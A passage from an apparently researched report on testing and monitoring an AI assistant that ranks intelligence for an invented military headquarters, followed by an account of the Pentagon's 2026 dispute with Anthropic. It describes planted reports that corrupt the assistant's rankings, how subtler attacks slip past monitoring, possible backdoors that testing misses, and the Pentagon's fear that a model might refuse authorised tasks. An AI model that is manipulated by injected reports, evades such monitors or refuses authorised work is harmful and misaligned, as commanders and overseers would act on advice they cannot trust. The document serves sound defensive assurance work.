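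The invented headquarters could use the same method, but pooling old and new results could mislead it. Officers caught 41 of 50 corrupted rankings in the exercise. Suppose they catch only six of the next ten that testers plant. The pooled result is 47 of 60, or 78 per cent, which raises the monthly chance of a bad decision from 10 to about 11 per cent. But if a new model arrived after the exercise, the first 50 results may no longer apply. The ten new results alone give a catch rate of 60 per cent and a monthly chance of about 19 per cent. Ten is a small sample, but the pooled figure would hide a possible problem. The headquarters should therefore restart the count after any change that calls for repeat testing.

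### Three indicators for the assistant

These indicators and thresholds are invented:

| Indicator | Threshold | Who must act | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily ranking with and without open-source reports | The first choice differs on three days in any ten | Head of the intelligence section | Rank only from the headquarters' own reports |
| Corrupted rankings planted by testers | Officers catch 13 or fewer of the latest 20 | Chief of staff | Staff rank by hand |
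| Nightly replay of the 2,000 planted reports | More than 25 change the ranking | Engineer responsible for the system | Return to the last tested version of the model |

Every threshold trades missed problems against false alarms. If officers still catch four in five corrupted rankings, a set of 20 results will wrongly reopen the claim about 9 per cent of the time. If they now catch only three in five, the same threshold will correctly reopen it 75 per cent of the time. At one planted corruption a week, 20 results take almost five months to collect, so this indicator can detect a slow decline but not a sudden one in the middle of a campaign.

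The nightly replay is much faster. At the original success rate of 0.7 per cent, the number of successful attacks would exceed 25 by chance on about one night in 400. A count above 25 would therefore suggest that the model, its instructions or its guardrails have changed. The replay uses only old attacks, so it cannot detect a new one.

An enemy could deliberately trigger the first fallback with a burst of dramatic news, and might gain if some of the true open-source reports are important. But the staff would lose less than if the whole assistant stopped.

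### What monitoring can miss

Monitoring works best when a failure is visible. After a successful attack on the assistant, the headquarters sees a fluent summary, a plausible ranking and an officer's approval, just as it does on a normal day. It may never learn that the advice was wrong, because the commander takes only one route and nobody finds out how the other would have gone.

The daily comparison misses some attacks. Suppose a news site truthfully reports that a bridge has collapsed, but a planted report makes the assistant ignore the story. The ranking with open-source reports then matches the ranking without them, so the comparison finds nothing. It also finds nothing if a false document is in the headquarters' own store, because both rankings use that store.

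A month without alarms can become more likely as the situation gets worse. With the original invented figures, the chance that officers catch no corrupted rankings in a month is about 66 per cent. Suppose the enemy finds subtler attacks that fool the model three times as often, and officers catch only one in five of the corrupted rankings. The chance of a month without a catch rises to about 73 per cent, while the chance of at least one bad decision rises from 10 per cent to about 72 per cent. An absence of alarms should therefore never count as evidence for the claim about the officer.

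Officers could audit past days by reading every report and making their own ranking. Each audit would take an officer a full working day, so one a week is probably the most a headquarters could manage. On the original figures, a corrupted ranking appears about once in 57 days, so weekly audits would find one roughly every 13 months. Planted corruptions provide much more information for the same effort, but only about how officers handle attacks the testers know about.

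### The Pentagon's change of supplier

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026 shows that a customer can lose a model for reasons no robustness test would predict. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out both sides' positions in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). Anthropic had agreed to drop most restrictions on military use of Claude but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon answered that no supplier could hold a veto over its operations.

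In his memo justifying the designation, Emil Michael also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Lin found that the government had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for its criticism, and found no explanation in the record of how the company could interfere with a deployed model. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

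In September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's second designation, made under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions, because the law before them did not require a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

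Both rulings stand for now. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request.

In an assurance case, Michael's technical claims would be defeaters of the argument about the supply chain. Lin's ruling means that the Pentagon supplied no evidence for them. Even so, the poisoning experiments described earlier suggest that testing before deployment might miss a backdoor. That doubt applies to any supplier's model, so changing supplier wouldn't resolve it.

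### What the old evidence is worth

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said that these companies' models and open ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron had taken over without disrupting operations (Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Palantir has an interest in saying so, and smooth operation is weak evidence that the new models can withstand attack.

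If the invented headquarters had to make the same change, its ranking test would no longer be valid. It should first replay its best old attacks on the new model. A successful attack would show within hours that the model is vulnerable. If they all fail, the headquarters has learned little, because the specialists tuned those attacks to the old model and need to search for new ones. The enemy's months of practice may also lose some value, though attacks developed on one model sometimes work on another.

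Time is the main difficulty. The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The headquarters' specialists could finish an eight-week search in that time, but 29 weekly tests of its officers would take 203 days, even if they started immediately. The third fallback in the table, a return to the last tested version, would be unavailable if an order banned that model.

Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. A second approved model would give the headquarters an alternative. But it would be a poor fallback without its own ranking test and its own trials with officers, repeated after every update, so the headquarters would have to gather evidence for both models.

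### What the buyer needs from the supplier

The contract should require notice before any change to the model, its compression, its built-in instructions or its guardrails, and should let the headquarters keep the tested version until it has checked the new one. In the Pentagon's own systems, a new Claude model completely replaced the old one, and the department and its cloud providers tested each before use. A customer using a model through someone else's online service may have no such control. The notice must also identify the exact version. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version instead of the government one.

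Testers need permission to attack the system and an automated way to do it. One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API, the interface other programs use to send requests. Without one, testers could not run 2,000 planted reports through the system overnight. Sankar argues that institutions should hold a model's weights themselves where necessary. This would prevent a supplier from changing the model without notice, but if the weights are public, the enemy can practise attacks on an identical copy.

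The headquarters and the supplier have to report incidents to each other. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and the government version of Claude recorded risk scores that the company could not read. A supplier in that position cannot warn a headquarters of an attack. The headquarters has to find the attack itself and send the supplier an unclassified example that uses the same trick. The supplier should report attacks on its other customers and any suspected tampering with its training data, within hours during a campaign. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. A headquarters that needs such reports now should require them in its contract.
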